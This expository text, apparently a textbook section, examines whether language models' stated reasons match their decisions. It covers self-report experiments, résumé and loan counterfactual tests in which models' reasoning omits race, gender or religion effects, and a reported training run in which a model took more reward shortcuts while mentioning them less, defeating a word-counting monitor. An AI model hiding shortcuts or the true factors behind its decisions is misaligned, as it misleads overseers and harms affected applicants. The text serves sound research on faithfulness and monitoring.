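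In the fourth group, people who kept or removed reasons for their film choices clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one made without their corrections, although the corrected summary predicted their choices no better. An auditor who collects reasons should therefore set aside some of each person's choices and check that the reasons help to predict them.

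## When a language model states the reasons for its own choices

Annotators can give reasons for preferring an answer, and a language model can do the same for its own choices. For example, a model that screens loan applications for a bank can produce a paragraph in a loan officer's vocabulary for every decision. CHiRPE's narratives described another model's prediction, but here the same model makes the choice and writes the explanation. Researchers can most easily check whether the explanation is faithful when they have put the factors behind the choice into the model themselves.

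### Planted preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth, who was buying a condo. For each customer, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the product. The customer always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices for each customer but never saw the weights.

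Here is an invented choice, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute | Planted weight | Condo A | Condo B | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +50 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +30 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +40 |
| Quiet | +80 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +70 |
| Walkable area | −10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +20 |
| **Sum with planted weights** | | **50** | **76** | |
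| **Sum with reported weights** | | **122** | **102** | |

This Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and chooses condo B. Common sense does not help predict such preferences, because the random weights are as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had the trained models make 50 new choices for each customer, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models actually used. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to consider a choice but report only the five weights, so a model couldn't infer its weights from its own earlier decisions.

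| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports from the trained models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New customers without planted weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New customers without planted weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

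The original models could only guess the weights from general knowledge, and they did so with almost no accuracy. The trained models' reports therefore contained information about their own preferences. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights the models used.

The researchers further trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This raised the 29% to about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy on this kind of task.

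The results for new customers matter most in practice, because nobody plants the weights in a working system, but they are also harder to interpret. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean wants in a breakfast cereal is probably similar to everyone else's, so an outsider might also guess those weights fairly well. The experiment did not test this. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. If a model had rarely reported negative weights, examples with many negative weights could make its reports more accurate without improving its access to its own decisions.

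A high correlation can also hide errors that matter to a reader. In the invented example, the reported weights correlate 0.89 with the planted ones, but they predict that Macbeth will choose condo A. Adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the correlation, so it can stay high even though the report turned a dislike of high ceilings into a liking for them. A more direct test would give people the reported weights and count how many of the model's choices they could predict.

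### The most important reason

Most explanations give one main reason instead of five weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such reasons in eight set-ups, using four families of language models with and without extended reasoning. Each model chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level, and the model named the attribute that had mattered most to its choice.

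Nobody had planted attribute weights in these models, so the researchers fitted a weighted sum to each model's earlier choices. They treated the attribute that contributed most to a predicted choice as the main driver of that choice.

The weighted sums predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. They matched most often for policies (69.7%) and less often for drugs (57.4%) and software (55.9%).

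These figures make the stated reasons look somewhat worse than they are. When the weighted sum predicts the wrong option, its main driver favours that option, so a model that gives a sensible reason for its actual choice can't match it. If nearly all the matches came from the 80.4% of choices that the sum predicted correctly, the match rate among those would be 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%. However, some matches were easy, because when the chosen drug was better on only one attribute, a model had only to name that attribute.

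The models also differed widely in how often they named the main driver of their choices. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named it for 85.2% of policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning named it for 36.8% of software choices. Extended reasoning improved the match for three of the four families in all three subjects, but worsened it for the fourth.

A mismatch does not prove that the stated reason is wrong, because the weighted sum only describes the model's behaviour, with the limits Hoffman pointed out. Freedman and Toni therefore treat the weighted sum as a reconstruction rather than the truth.

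### One résumé, two names

Researchers can change one fact in a case, leave the rest alone and run the language model again. This was impossible with the invented hospital's records, where every confused patient had come by ambulance.

Suppose a company runs 500 résumés twice, under two different names. The model gives the same answer both times for 445 of them. It offers an interview to 40 only under the first name and to 15 only under the second. The gap in interview rates is (40 − 15) / 500, or 5 percentage points. If the name had no systematic effect, the 55 changed decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split:

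(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the name almost certainly affects the decisions. A single changed decision would be much weaker evidence, since any small change in wording might reverse a close decision.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this method to hiring decisions. The researchers gave language models pairs of résumés that were identical except for names and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the differences reached up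 to 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

The researchers then used keywords and a review by GPT-4o to search the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which produced longer reasoning before it answered. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged this.

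In one published pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker have the same résumé, with about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. Both explanations list that background and the résumé's format as possible concerns. Williams gets an interview on the grounds that her skills would transfer to a technology company, while Baker is rejected partly on the grounds of the same background. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would find nothing wrong with it.

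Removing names may not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés that mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models still favoured one group of candidates. The universities also differ in prestige, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of race.

Evidence from inside the models helps here. In four openly available models, the researchers located the direction in the internal activity that separates Black from white applicants, and another that separates men from women. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint. If v is the internal activity, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, the edited activity is

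v − (v·u − b)u.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, including those due to universities. It did so even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented cases, which suggests that the models were responding to race and gender and not only to something correlated with them. The researchers could not edit the commercial models whose reasoning they had searched, so the two kinds of evidence come from different models.

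### Looking for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other factors that seven language models left out of their stated reasons for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Another language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without. A program then counts the changed decisions, using a stricter significance threshold because it tests many factors.

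A factor counts as omitted if it shifts decisions but the reasoning mentions it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Calling the factor irrelevant counts as mentioning it.

In the loan task, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one case where it did not, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and a minor one in the other. The search also found factors that earlier studies had not looked for, including Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

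Written reasoning does cite some factors, though. Among the factor-model combinations that did not count as omissions, 83% were ruled out because the reasoning cited the factor. The omitted factors also had fairly small effects, typically 3 to 5 points in hiring.

### Training that changes what the reasoning mentions

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that the company analysed to estimate how training affects written reasoning. In this run, which was not part of any released model, the model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly.

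Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought that its behaviour was improving.

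In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change, although it is only one comparison.

Leaving the reasoning out of the grading may not be enough to keep it faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers during training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as another cause of uninformative reasoning.

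Measured faithfulness varies widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's test of 12 openly available models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models mentioned using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. These percentages are not directly comparable, because studies define and detect a mention differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) concerns this problem, particularly how results depend on the classifier that judges the reasoning.

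### Checking a stated reason

A stated reason can be true and still leave out something important. Suppose a bank's language model rejects applicants from a majority religion if their debts exceed 40% of their income, but rejects applicants from a minority religion only if their debts exceed 42%. An applicant from the majority religion with debts of 41% receives the explanation "declined because debt is too high relative to income". If a loan officer changes the debts to 39% and reruns the model, it approves the loan. The explanation therefore passes a fair test and correctly identifies what the applicant could change. But the model would also have approved the loan if the officer had kept the debts at 41% and changed the applicant's religion.

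An expert can therefore treat a clear stated reason as a good candidate for a factor that mattered, and can test it by changing that factor in the same case. But the expert can't infer that nothing else mattered. To check that, the bank has to change the other factors one at a time across many applications. With an effect as small as 3.7 points, 100 applications would yield only about four more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. Even if exactly four decisions changed, all in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 applications for each factor.

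The bank should run this check with the exact prompt it uses for real applicants, and repeat it whenever it changes the prompt or the model. In the hiring experiments, the same models showed almost no gap until the prompt described a real company.
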